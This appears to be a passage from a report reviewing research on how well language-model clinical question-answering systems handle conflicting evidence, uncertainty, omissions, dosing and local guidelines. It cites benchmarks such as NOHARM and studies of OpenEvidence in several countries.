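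"It is uncertain whether spinal manipulation helps headaches. For headaches that start in the neck, the only trial that accounted for placebo effects found no clear benefit. For migraine, a review found the trials too weak to support a firm conclusion. A chiropractic guideline favours manipulation for both, but calls the evidence on tension-type headache equivocal. All three sources date from 2011, and a search for newer reviews found the following."

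This version gives the main conclusion first, explains why the sources disagree, and separates types of headache that the question had lumped together.

### Why sources disagree

The right way to handle a conflict depends on its cause. The simplest conflict is between studies of unequal quality. In *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*, Lima, Mirza and Guyatt (2023) explain that GRADE raters start randomised trials at high certainty and observational studies at low, then adjust for problems such as inconsistent results, indirect evidence and unpublished studies. One large, sound trial can therefore outweigh several weak studies that point the other way, and a system that counts papers for and against would get this wrong.

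Two sound systematic reviews can also disagree. In *How can clinicians choose between conflicting and discordant systematic reviews?*, Lunny, Thirugnanasampanthar and colleagues (2022) mention 24 reviews on vitamin D and fractures, many with conflicting results. They tested the Jadad algorithm, a stepwise procedure from 1997 for choosing the best review, by repeating 21 published uses of it. They chose a different review from the original users in 13 cases, although the findings pointed in the same direction in 18. They advise choosing the review that is closest to the question, most recent, most comprehensive and least prone to bias. If these criteria don't settle the choice, Kell and colleagues want the system to tell the clinician about the disagreement. Since trained researchers often choose different reviews, it would be unfair to mark a system wrong just for choosing a different one.

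Guidelines can conflict because their authors interpret the same trial differently. *ARCagent* (Chen, 2026) gives an example from ME/CFS, a long-term illness whose symptoms get worse after exertion. NICE now advises against graded exercise therapy, in which patients increase their activity by fixed steps, and against cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) as a primary treatment. The German institute IQWiG appraised the same trial data and reported a short-term benefit from CBT. Lima and colleagues suggest checking whether each guideline rests on an up-to-date systematic review, considers every outcome that matters to patients, matches the strength of its advice to the evidence, and manages conflicts of interest. Guidelines may also differ because countries have different resources, which isn't a conflict of evidence.

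New evidence can make a sound guideline outdated. The 2021 European heart failure guideline did not recommend SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of diabetes drug, for patients whose hearts still pump normally. Trials published shortly after the panel's deadline gave high-certainty evidence that these drugs reduce hospital admissions in such patients. Lima and colleagues note that the guideline was still unchanged in February 2023. A system that always ranked guidelines above trials would have given outdated advice for over a year, while one that always followed the newest paper would change its advice with every small trial. The system should instead reassess the whole body of evidence with the new trials included.

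Finally, a retrieved passage can contradict what the language model learned in training. GRADE has no rule for this, because nobody can appraise what a model learned in training as they would a study. The clinician can inspect the passage, which is a good reason to prefer it if it comes from a sound source. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that keeps the model's knowledge separate from the retrieved sources until it combines them, so that any conflict can be weighed first.

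### Do models reach the same conclusions as expert reviewers?

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave models the studies behind 100 Cochrane reviews and compared the models' conclusions with the reviewers'. Each of the 284 questions was about whether an outcome was higher with one treatment than with another, lower, or the same. The models could also answer that the effect was uncertain or that there was insufficient data.

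The best of the 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of the questions (95% confidence interval 56.4% to 68.5%), and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. The models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, and often gave a firmer answer. Even with a second prompt to consider the study design and population and grade the evidence, they did worse when fewer of the studies supported the right answer. Medical fine-tuning didn't help either.

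DeepSeek V3 was right 92.5% of the time when all the studies agreed with the review's conclusion, but only 41.2% of the time when none did. Part of this gap comes from the measure rather than from how the model handles conflict, because Polzak and colleagues counted a study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the right answer from that study alone. A model that can answer correctly from each study separately will usually do so from all of them together. When no single study leads it to the right answer, the model has to pool the results or judge them too weak, which is much harder. The models also had the full text of only 114 of the 329 articles, and abstracts often omit the details needed to judge bias.

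Still, about six in ten is too low to trust a model from that period to appraise a set of trials on its own. Clinicians most need help when studies conflict or evidence is missing, because when trials agree, there is probably already a clear guideline.

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, from September 2025, tested what models know about the evidence when given no documents. Its questions came from 8,533 Cochrane abstracts. GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had to answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence", rate the quality of the evidence, and state whether trials and observational studies disagreed. GPT-5 gave the right answer 67.8% of the time but the right quality rating only 38.8% of the time. For GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 60.3% and 32.1%.

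The quality scores are a little harsh, because one permitted rating was "missing", for abstracts that didn't report the quality of the evidence, and a model could hardly work that out from the question. GPT-4o also wrote the answer key, and when the researchers checked 100 of its items by hand, 86 were fully consistent with the abstract. But these problems don't explain why GPT-5 was so poor at recognising gaps in the evidence. It identified only 37% of the 1,054 questions labelled "no evidence", and only 30% of its "no evidence" answers were right. It also missed most of the reported disagreements between trials and observational studies.

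Both models did better on frequently cited reviews, with GPT-5's accuracy rising from 59.1% for the least-cited to 79.1% for the most-cited. The age of the reviews did not explain this, so the likely reason is that well-known findings appear more often in the training data. A clinician asking about an obscure treatment would therefore get less reliable help than one asking about aspirin.

On questions that GPT-5 had first got wrong, it answered 79% correctly after seeing the review's own abstract. It answered 23% correctly with three other relevant abstracts from PubMed and 10% with random abstracts, about what it might have got by trying again. GPT-5 was much better at reading a good summary of the evidence than at working without one, so it is especially important for a system to find an existing review before trying to weigh the trials itself.

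### Can a model grade the evidence?

Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, collected 20,611 clinical claims whose evidence had been graded on a four-level scale and asked 22 open models to state each claim's grade. The models' answers were no better than chance.

He then trained a simple statistical tool to predict the grade from the numbers inside each model as it processed the claim. Its median score was 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. The models therefore contained some information about the strength of the evidence that their answers did not reflect. However, most of this information came from the wording of the claims, and the tool did not generalize to new topics or other grading schemes. Most of the claims came from single trials that software had ranked for quality, so the grades only roughly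 indicated what a GRADE panel would decide.

The models had at most 70 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may do better. Even so, a product shouldn't ask its language model for a grade and present it as if a panel had assigned it. Copying a published rating, where one exists, is safer.

Current models answer questions about guidelines very well but often fail to show which evidence applies to a patient. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenEvidence, on Chinese-language material. Every system scored at least 97.5% on 319 questions about guidelines. On 365 real laboratory reports, where the systems had to identify the clinical problem themselves, they earned an average of 16.5% of the points for stating the relevant rule and naming a source for it.

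The systems earned 36.6% of the points for applying evidence to the patient. Every system did better at this than at stating and sourcing the evidence, which suggests that some used the right rule without stating it. In those cases the advice may be right, but the clinician can't see how strong the supporting evidence is.

### When retrieved passages contradict each other

A system that uses retrieval has to produce one answer from several passages. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when two passages disagree. It has 920 items based on 81 yes-or-no health questions, such as whether coffee helps people lose weight. Each item includes one web page that supports the correct answer and another that contradicts it.

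In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) ran the test on six small open models. The table shows the models' average accuracy next to the result Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4o.

| Pages given to the model | Six small models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 77.5% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 97.5% |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% | 94.5% |
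| Both, incorrect page first | 71.4% | 81.1% |

The six small models answered most questions correctly without help, but got more than half wrong after reading an incorrect page. This is partly because they were instructed to answer from the page provided. But a commercial product gives its model a similar instruction, so it could have the same weakness if its search returns a bad source.

The effect of page order is more worrying, because the evidence stays the same. When Han and colleagues swapped the two pages, 11.4% to 25.2% of answers changed, depending on the model. All six models did better with the correct page first, but some of the other small models that Zhang and colleagues tested did slightly better with it last. A chance difference in wording can change which passage a search ranks first, so it could also change the answer without the clinician knowing.

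The test allowed only "yes" or "no", so the models could not report the disagreement. Many of its pages were also informal consumer articles, and models may respond differently to a conflict between two sound reviews. But a developer could easily adapt the method by running each question twice, with the passages in reverse order the second time, and flagging any answer that changed. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes another approach, in which the system arranges supporting and opposing passages into a report, with their sources, before it chooses an answer.

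### When guidelines contradict each other

Chen's ARCagent handles conflicts between ME/CFS guidelines by keeping a list of known disagreements. When a question mentions a disputed topic, such as CBT, the software checks whether the retrieved passages come from guidelines on opposite sides. If they do, it instructs the language model to present both positions with their sources. Experts can update the list without retraining the model, but someone has to notice each disagreement first, and a question with unexpected wording may not trigger the check.

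Chen tested ARCagent, which runs on Grok-4.20, on 1,200 questions, some of them about conflicts between guidelines. On the conflict questions, ARCagent covered 92.5% of the expected points, compared with 90.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 89.4% for GPT-5.5. Grok-4.20 scored 87.6% by itself and 86.2% with a simpler form of retrieval.

This is weak evidence that the list of disagreements helps. Chen designed both the system and the test, and a small language model graded the answers. Three medical graduate students also rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. Across all question types, they gave ARCagent 93.6% and Grok-4.20 alone 94.1%, so ARCagent's advantage disappeared. The study may be more useful as evidence that current general models already describe this well-known controversy fairly well.

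Guidelines for different diseases can conflict when one patient has both. For example, someone losing weight may need extra protein to preserve muscle, but advanced kidney disease calls for limiting it. In *Large Language Model Dietary Recommendations for Multimorbidity with Conflicting Guidelines*, Göz, Dikilitaş and colleagues (2026) invented 76 patient cases and had nine models plan each patient's diet in Turkish and English. A dietitian had approved the rules for resolving each conflict, such as giving the kidney limit priority.

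The five commercial models fully resolved between 57% and 89% of the conflicts, with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 doing best. The older open model Llama 3.3 70B resolved 5% in English and none in Turkish. Language models graded the answers, and the dietitian agreed with them on 90% of the 300 items she checked.

Göz and colleagues found this weakness only because they scored each conflict separately. In the overall scores, averaged over all nine models, plans for patients with conflicting conditions did slightly better than plans for patients whose two conditions called for similar diets. The test also assumed that every conflict had an accepted resolution, so it can't show how the models would behave when experts disagree.

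### Does confidence match accuracy?

A clinician needs to know how strong the evidence is and how likely the system is to have reported it correctly. The two can differ, since a system could be almost certain that the evidence for a treatment is very weak. GRADE rates the evidence. According to *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a low rating means that the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate. Calibration is how closely the system's confidence matches how often it is right.

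Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gives each answer a probability of being correct. It gives 90% to 60 of the answers, and 48 of those (80%) are right. It gives 60% to the other 40, and 24 of those (60%) are right. The system is well calibrated at the lower level but overconfident by 10 percentage points at the higher one. Researchers often combine such gaps into the expected calibration error, which weights each group by its share of the answers:

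expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵢ / *N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ| = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i* and *N* is the total. An error of zero is perfect, but a low error doesn't guarantee that the confidence is useful. The system got 72 of the 100 answers right, so if it had given 72% to every answer, its error would have been zero, but the confidence wouldn't have helped the clinician choose which answers to check.

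Han and colleagues found that the small models had an average calibration error of 0.057 when given the correct page and 0.456 when given an incorrect one. With the incorrect page, a correct answer had a 48% chance of getting a higher confidence score than a wrong one, slightly worse than a coin toss. Confidence scores were therefore least informative when the retrieved source was bad, which is when a clinician would most need a warning.

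These figures come from probabilities inside the model, which clinicians don't normally see. Instead, clinicians see phrases such as "may help" or, in some products, a percentage the model has written. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were more overconfident on harder questions because their stated confidence didn't fall enough as difficulty rose. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did better. But good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another, as the rheumatology study showed.

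### Admitting that there is no answer

Abstention means declining to answer or to recommend anything. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) studied it using four versions of each multiple-choice medical question: the original, one with an added option to abstain, one with crucial information removed, and one with both changes.

The researchers measured uncertainty with conformal prediction, which uses a set of test questions to work out how many answers a model must list to include the correct one at least 90% of the time. A longer list means more uncertainty. For most models, adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty much more than removing the crucial information did. Larger models and instructions to reason step by step made little difference.

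This is rather backwards, since missing information is the better reason for doubt. It also suggests that developers should explicitly allow their systems to decline. In Afrasyab's later test, GPT-5.5 usually answered that there was too little information when it was given that option, which fits that advice.

Reporting that no research exists, as in Kell's example of speech therapy for slurred speech, is different from declining to answer because the question lacks information. If the system says "there is no evidence that speech therapy helps", readers may think that it doesn't help, when it may never have been tested. The system should say that it found no relevant trials and, ideally, where it looked. Trials may exist even if the system finds none, since the chatbots in Liu's study missed many.

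### What refusing costs

A system can make its answers more accurate by answering fewer questions. Suppose it would answer 90 out of 100 questions correctly. If it declines 30 questions, including 7 of the 10 it would have got wrong, its accuracy on the remaining 70 rises to 96%, but it also withholds 23 correct answers. This may be worthwhile if the clinician then opens a reliable reference work, but may not be if the clinician guesses or gives up, as clinicians already do with many of their questions.

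Answering fewer questions also improves accuracy only if the system declines the ones it is likely to get wrong. When Han and colleagues gave models only the incorrect page, the models were slightly less accurate on the half of the questions they were more confident about than on the full set. The researchers then trained a detector to recognise confidently wrong answers. Using both the detector and the model's confidence to choose which half to answer raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points over using confidence alone.

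That improvement probably overstates what a product could achieve. The researchers trained a separate detector for each arrangement of pages, so this one was trained only on cases where the page was wrong. In practice, it isn't known in advance whether the page is wrong. A version that had to work across arrangements did no better than chance when the page was wrong.

Whether a system should refuse a question also depends on who is asking. Refusing to give a drug dose may be sensible when a patient asks and unhelpful when a doctor does. ARCagent has separate modes for the two, and declines requests for specific doses in the patient mode. Chen's test included questions that a system should decline, such as requests for prescriptions, and every system scored lower on these than on any other kind. The general models scored between 69% and 76%. A test of clinical systems should count both unnecessary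 refusals and answers that the system should not have given as errors.

### One answer, with its strength

A recommendation can state its strength and still be clear. Clinicians with three minutes to spare may reasonably want one answer, and a page of caveats could be as unhelpful as a refusal, but the word "strong" or "conditional" adds almost nothing to the reading time. Lima and colleagues regard stating the strength as part of clarity, and give the example of a COVID-19 guideline that makes a strong recommendation for corticosteroids in severe or critical illness. If the recommendation were conditional instead, the clinician would know to discuss the choice with the patient.

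The system can state the size of the benefit just as briefly. For example, the World Health Organization estimated that among patients with severe or critical COVID-19, 110 per 1,000 would die with the drug baricitinib and 130 per 1,000 without it, and rated that evidence as high certainty.

A system can't work out the strength of a recommendation from the certainty of the evidence alone. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* explains that panels are more likely to make strong recommendations when certainty is high. But a panel may reasonably make one on low certainty evidence if the illness is life-threatening, or if a treatment's harms are certain but its benefits are doubtful. Outside such cases, Lima and colleagues treat a strong recommendation based on low certainty evidence as a warning sign about the guideline. The system should therefore report both ratings exactly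 as the source gives them.

Leaving out the strength of a recommendation can change the advice. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, 14 of 90 ChatGPT outputs had major deviations from German guidelines. In six of those, ChatGPT recommended adjuvant treatment (further treatment after the main one) where the guideline made it optional or allowed monitoring instead. A patient who would prefer monitoring might not learn that it was an option.

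Some clinicians will still read only the first line, so that line has to state the uncertainty. For the headache question, the system could begin with "It is uncertain whether spinal manipulation helps" and list the three sources underneath. This gives clinicians a single answer that they can read as quickly as a misleading "yes".

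## Does the answer say what to do for this patient in this place?

A system can cite sound sources and report their uncertainty accurately, yet leave the clinician unsure what to prescribe. To act on an answer, a clinician has to know the dose, which patients the advice suits and what would rule it out. The clinician also has to be able to follow the advice with the drugs, tests and money available locally.

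### From a drug name to a recommendation

Suppose a family doctor in England asks, "Which antibiotic should I use for a woman with a urinary tract infection?" The shortest reasonable answer is "nitrofurantoin", which states a fact but, like "trimethoprim 200mg", doesn't give the doctor enough information to write a prescription.

A system might summarise the literature instead: "Trials have compared nitrofurantoin with several other antibiotics for lower urinary infections, with broadly similar cure rates. Resistance to trimethoprim varies between regions." The doctor now knows more about the research but still has to choose a drug, a dose and a length of treatment.

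A conditional recommendation makes those choices and gives their limits:

"For a woman who is not pregnant and has no fever or pain over the kidneys, the NICE guideline recommends modified-release nitrofurantoin, 100 mg twice a day for three days, if her estimated glomerular filtration rate is at least 45 ml per minute. If that form is unavailable, the dose is 50 mg four times a day. If her kidney function is too low, the clinician should choose another drug using local resistance data. She should return if she is no better in two days, or at once if she develops a fever."

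Most people could read this in under half a minute. Stating the conditions also helps the doctor notice when the advice doesn't fit. If the patient is pregnant, the doctor would see the problem in the first line, whereas the word "nitrofurantoin" alone wouldn't alert them to it.

Advice for a particular patient is harder to generate than facts, because several conditions can apply to one patient at once. *NPCBench* (2026) tests this for nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat behind the nose. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.0% on recalling guidelines and 92.5% on applying single pieces of guidance, but 71.9% on planning care for cases with several interacting factors. Each task used different questions, which may explain some of the drop. But GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly identical scores on the first two tasks and scored 63.5% and 51.8% on planning. Both models faced the same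 cases, so the difference suggests that planning is partly a separate skill.

Early evaluations of OpenEvidence support the same conclusion. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform* reviewed 11 of them and found that the product performed best on structured questions covered by guidelines and was less consistent on complex cases.

### What the answer leaves out

An answer can harm a patient through what it omits as well as what it recommends. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that measures both kinds of harm. Its 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties, come from electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor sends a specialist a question about a patient. The researchers changed details so that nobody could identify the patients.

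For each case, several language models proposed both sensible and harmful actions a doctor might take. Merging duplicates left 4,249 options, such as ordering a particular test or starting a particular drug. Three physicians, including at least two specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9 on whether its benefits outweighed its harms. Leaving out an option rated 7 or higher counts as an error of omission, and recommending one rated 3 or lower counts as an error of commission. The ratings also reflect how badly an error could hurt the patient.

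In a simplified example for a urinary infection, the appropriate actions are a urine test, a first-line antibiotic and advice on when to return. Advanced imaging, opioids and referral to an emergency department are inappropriate. A system that named the right antibiotic but gave no advice on when to return would make an error of omission.

The first version, from December 2025, covered 31 models. The worst model made at least one severe error in 22.2% of cases, and the best in about 9%. Omissions accounted for 76.6% of all severe errors. Part of that share comes from the make-up of the option lists, since omissions also accounted for 63.9% of severe errors by a program that picked options at random.

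In the current version, from 2026, Wu and colleagues tested newer models and added ten variants of each case, for a total of 1,100 tasks. Specialists judged that the changes in these variants should not affect the advice. The share of cases with potential for severe harm now ranges from 2.9% to 24.6%, and omissions account for more than 80% of severe errors.

The two versions aren't directly comparable. A control that always recommends doing nothing had a severe error in about 29% of cases in the first version and 37% in the second, so the scoring must have changed. If anything, that change should have raised the models' error rates too, so the improvement in the best models is probably real. Every model's advice was also potentially less harmful than doing nothing, which matters when a question would otherwise go unanswered.

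These percentages describe what could happen if a clinician treated the answer as a complete plan, not how often patients would come to harm. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a clinician might provide anyway. A kidney specialist would probably add a missing blood test, but a family doctor who asked because the problem was unfamiliar might not.

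A detailed, conditional answer can also be wrong. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to the immunotherapy drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, contacting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion, preventive drugs and a check of vital signs every 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues present GPT-5.5's answer as the stronger one. Gemini's plan includes precautions throughout and a rule for stopping, so a doctor outside oncology could easily mistake it for the safer advice.

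Telling a system to mention everything isn't a good remedy. In the first version of the study, models that included more of the necessary actions also tended to include more actions of doubtful value. Safety scores were highest for systems between the extremes. A long list also takes time to read, and the one essential test may be far down.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found more harm from omissions than from bad recommendations. Its researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis plan before running the test, which makes it harder to select a convenient result afterwards. The six models' average omission scores ranged from 0.79 to 2.28, while four of the six scored below 0.5 for harmful recommendations. Anthropic's Opus had the lowest omission score, but Opus also did the scoring, and language models can rate their own answers too highly. This casts more doubt on the ranking than on the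 overall pattern, which matches NOHARM's.

### The right drug at the wrong dose

NOHARM is less informative about doses. An answer that names the right drug with a different dose or duration gets half credit, although a tenfold overdose can be worse than no drug. Researchers therefore need to test dosing separately.

Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison reviewed the literature on OpenEvidence and put specific drug therapy questions to it themselves, according to WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a note by a group of Wisconsin medical librarians. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes two of the errors they found. OpenEvidence recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart medication, and it answered a question about managing a miscarriage by summarising research that didn't apply.

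A clinician can check a dose against the drug's official label in a minute or so. The error in the miscarriage answer is harder to catch, because the research may be real and the summary may read well. The clinician usually has to open the studies and read who took part to notice that they concerned a different situation.

Two examples show that such errors happen, but not how often. Jessica Bergsbaken, who led the work, recommends using AI tools together with other resources. That seems reasonable for doses, whatever the error rate.

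Other evidence on dosing is more limited or comes from interested parties. *Popular AI models get medication doses wrong, some dangerously* (Hughes, 2026) reports research by Doximity, an American clinical AI company, in which the company's own dose verification tool did better than general models. Doximity chose the test and sells the tool, so the size of the tool's advantage needs independent confirmation. Checking doses in a separate step is still sensible, because a dose is one of the few parts of an answer that software can compare with a database.

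Pharmacy Times (2026) describes a comparison of several tools in which ChatGPT gave accurate drug information only 40% of the time. Most of the tools' inaccuracies were in advice about missed doses. That advice depends on the drug, how late the patient is and when the next dose is due, so a tool that gives the standard dose correctly may still give the wrong advice about a missed one.

### How the right answer changes with the place

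The correct treatment for a urinary infection varies from place to place, even for identical patients. NICE recommends nitrofurantoin for three days. NOHARM, which American doctors built, gives "nitrofurantoin 100 mg" twice a day for five days as an example treatment option. Both durations are defensible, but an answer that follows NICE could lose half the credit for its duration if it is marked against an American list.

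Local antibiotic resistance can change the choice of drug. Suppose that doctors in two towns each give trimethoprim to 100 women with these infections, and that the bacteria resist it in 10 women in the first town and 40 in the second. Doctors need recent results from the local laboratory to know the resistance rate in their town, because a summary of international trials doesn't give it.

The right advice also depends on which drugs and tests are available and what they cost. The NICE recommendation includes an alternative for when the modified-release capsules are out of stock. It also relies on a measure of kidney function, which a rural clinic without a laboratory may not be able to get, so a doctor there needs advice based on age and medical history instead. If patients pay for their own medicine, a cheaper drug they can afford to finish may work better than an ideal one they stop after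 a day.

National guidelines reflect many of these differences. For a suspected stroke, American protocols start with a CT scan, which quickly rules out bleeding so that doctors can give a clot-dissolving drug. French and Korean protocols put more weight on an early MRI scan, which shows more about the cause and likely outcome. Each hospital organises its staff and scanners around one approach, so a doctor who follows advice written for the other may delay treatment.

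Setting sensitivity is whether an answer changes when the setting calls for a different one. A good system should also keep the same answer when the setting makes no difference. *Does Country Matter?* (2026) tested language models on screening for chronic kidney disease, and some predictions shifted when the researchers changed only the country in the prompt. The disease is more common in some countries than others, so a shift isn't always wrong. But the researchers suspect the models were reacting to associations with the country's name rather than to real medical patterns. If so, two patients with the same test results could get different advice for no good reason.

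### Whose guideline does the model follow?

The clearest test of whether systems adapt their answers to the setting comes from radiology. For *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 cases in which an American guideline on brain or spine imaging conflicted with one from France, Britain, Canada or a European society. They gave the cases to OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek R1 from China and Mistral Large from France, and two radiologists compared the answers with the guidelines.

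When the prompt named no guideline, all three models followed the American one in 27 of the 30 cases. This isn't necessarily an error, because the prompt was in English and named no country. The French version of the same cases is stronger evidence of error, because the models still gave the American answer 24 to 26 times.

The researchers then told the models which guideline to use. The table shows how often each model followed it correctly. They repeated the test with web search switched on, and again with the full guideline attached.

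| Model | American guideline, named only | Other guideline, named only | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with full text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

A French doctor who asked for the French recommendation by name would therefore have received something else about two times in three. Bazerbachi and colleagues attribute this to training data dominated by English text and American research. This explanation fits the finding that the French and Chinese models showed the same tendency as the American one.

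The researchers chose only cases where guidelines conflict, so these rates are much higher than a doctor would see in ordinary use. They tested the three models in March and April 2025, so the results are more than a year old. MedGemma 1.5, a small medical model that Google released in January 2026, did no better. When told in English to follow the non-American guideline, it did so in one case out of 30. Larger current models may well have improved, and many now search the web by default. Web search more than doubled o3's score, but it has to find the right country's guideline, and DeepSeek R1 failed half the time even with search.

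### OpenEvidence in six countries

*Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) examined whether OpenEvidence adapts to the user's location. Eleven clinicians in the United States, Canada, Uruguay, Kenya, Taiwan and Oman entered standard questions about ten common conditions, such as high blood pressure, pneumonia and a child's sore throat. Each prompt began with the clinician's hospital and country. The clinicians rated only answers within their expertise, which produced 80 evaluations.

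Raters judged about 88% of the answers completely or almost entirely accurate, and gave 73% one of the top two ratings for comprehensiveness. American users agreed slightly more strongly than users elsewhere that the treatment plans matched guidelines, with a median of 1.5 against 2 on a scale where 1 is strong agreement. The gap was much wider on whether the references included work by local experts, with a median of 2 for American users and 5 for the others.

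The specific gaps are more worrying than the averages. Answers for the Kenyan clinician left out malaria and tuberculosis as possible causes of illness, including malaria in a child with a fever. An answer that omits malaria can be dangerous in Nairobi even if every sentence in it is accurate. The Canadian clinician's question about a suspected heart attack returned no guideline from the Canadian Cardiovascular Society. None of the references came from the Global South, broadly the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

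The comparison between countries is weak, though. The raters were the study's authors, and they knew where each answer came from. Only three of the eleven worked in the United States, and four were in Taiwan. If the American raters were more lenient, the results would look much the same. The researchers also didn't repeat questions within a country, so they can't separate the effect of location from ordinary variation between runs. They ran the searches in June and July 2025, and the product has changed since. The missing diagnoses and guidelines are better evidence than the ratings because anyone can confirm the omissions by reading the answers.

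A twelfth clinician, in India, could not take part because OpenEvidence did not accept an Indian registration number.

### Larger tests in Kenya and Rwanda

Two larger studies found more favourable results for general models. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues (2026) gave 507 cases written by Kenyan nurses to five models and to Kenyan doctors. Six experienced Kenyan family physicians rated the answers without being told who had produced them.

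The doctors averaged 2.86 out of 5 for alignment with guidelines, and the models averaged between 4.25 and 4.72. The doctors averaged a much higher 4.33 for regional, cultural and resource-specific factors, though the best model, o3, reached 4.86. The doctors scored lowest on whether their answers left out critical information.

For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from community health workers in Rwanda, who have much less training than nurses. About a fifth of the questions were about malaria. Experts rated answers to 506 of the 5,609 questions from five language models and from local doctors and nurses, and all five models scored higher than both groups. Gemini 2, for example, beat the doctors by an average of 0.83 points out of 5.

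Rutunda and colleagues also tested 105 of the questions in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language. Four models scored only 0.15 points lower on average than in English. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron, produced nothing usable. A hospital therefore can't rely on whether a model was trained for medicine to predict if it will work in the local language.

The instructions probably explain some of why these models did so well on local context when OpenEvidence missed malaria. Mwaniki and colleagues told each model to act as a professor of primary healthcare in Kenya, use local guidelines and suit the advice to a community nurse. The sources may also matter, because OpenEvidence builds its answers from published papers, most of them American in Benjamin's study, while a general model can draw on whatever it has learned about Kenya. Nobody has yet tested these explanations by giving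 the same questions and instructions to OpenEvidence and a general model.

The high ratings should also be discounted somewhat. The doctors in Kenya wrote about 100 words per answer, while the models wrote between 377 and 1,015. Longer answers have room to cover more, and the difference in length makes it easy to guess whether a doctor or a model wrote an answer. An answer of 1,015 words takes more than four minutes to read. The doctors were advising nurses, so they could reasonably leave out what a nurse would know, and over half of the doctors had less than a year's experience. The raters also often disagreed, with agreement ranging from slightly worse than chance to moderate.

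Neither study checked whether a recommended drug was in stock. A rater in Nairobi can judge that advice sounds right for a Kenyan clinic, but the clinic may have run out of the drug. Mwaniki and colleagues say that some of the doctors' scores may have been lower because the doctors sensibly allowed for shortages and costs.

### Building on local guidance

Attaching the full guideline was the most effective fix in Bazerbachi's experiment, and some developers build systems that work from guideline text. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) describes a retrieval system for NICE guidelines. *SafeLLM* (2026) uses local guidelines from University College London Hospitals and Somerset NHS Trust as well as NICE guidelines. It first picks the guideline that best matches the question, then extracts the relevant text instead of rewriting it, so the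 model is less likely to replace a local dose with a more familiar one.

A hospital's own guideline often already answers the local questions, because the people who wrote it know which antibiotics the pharmacy stocks and what the laboratory has been finding. But such guidelines cover fewer topics. The SafeLLM researchers tested their system on 25 guidelines from the London hospitals and six from Somerset. For a question outside the collection, the system has to use national or international sources, and it should alert the clinician when it does.

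Where written guidance is scarce, developers can train a model further on local questions and answers. *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (Ajibade, Odunsi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama model that HelpMum, a Nigerian organisation, trained on more than 36,000 question-and-answer pairs about maternal health. The model's overall score rose by only 4.9%, but the number of critical problems in its answers halved, and clinicians preferred it to the original in 78% of cases. HelpMum was evaluating its own product on 100 questions, so another team should repeat the test. The model is also harder to update than a retrieval system. If Nigeria changed its advice on a drug in pregnancy, HelpMum would have to train the model again instead of just adding a new document.

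### Can the clinician supply the context?

Developers can argue that their software doesn't need information about the patient or the place, because the clinician has it. There is a good deal of truth in this. A doctor who has worked in a clinic for a year knows which drugs run out and how long a scan takes, and no published source is likely to match that. The Kenyan results support the argument, since the doctors scored far better on local factors than on following guidelines. A system that supplied the guidelines could complement a doctor who knows the clinic.

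The argument is weaker for facts about the patient. Clinicians have to know which facts matter in order to supply them, and many of their questions fall outside their specialty. A doctor who rarely prescribes nitrofurantoin may not think to mention kidney function. In the consultations behind NOHARM, the Stanford specialists read the patient's chart before replying, so they could find a fact that the family doctor had left out. A question answering system usually has only what the clinician typed. When Wu and colleagues prepared the NOHARM cases, reviewers had to adjust the recommendations or add missing details in 61% of them.

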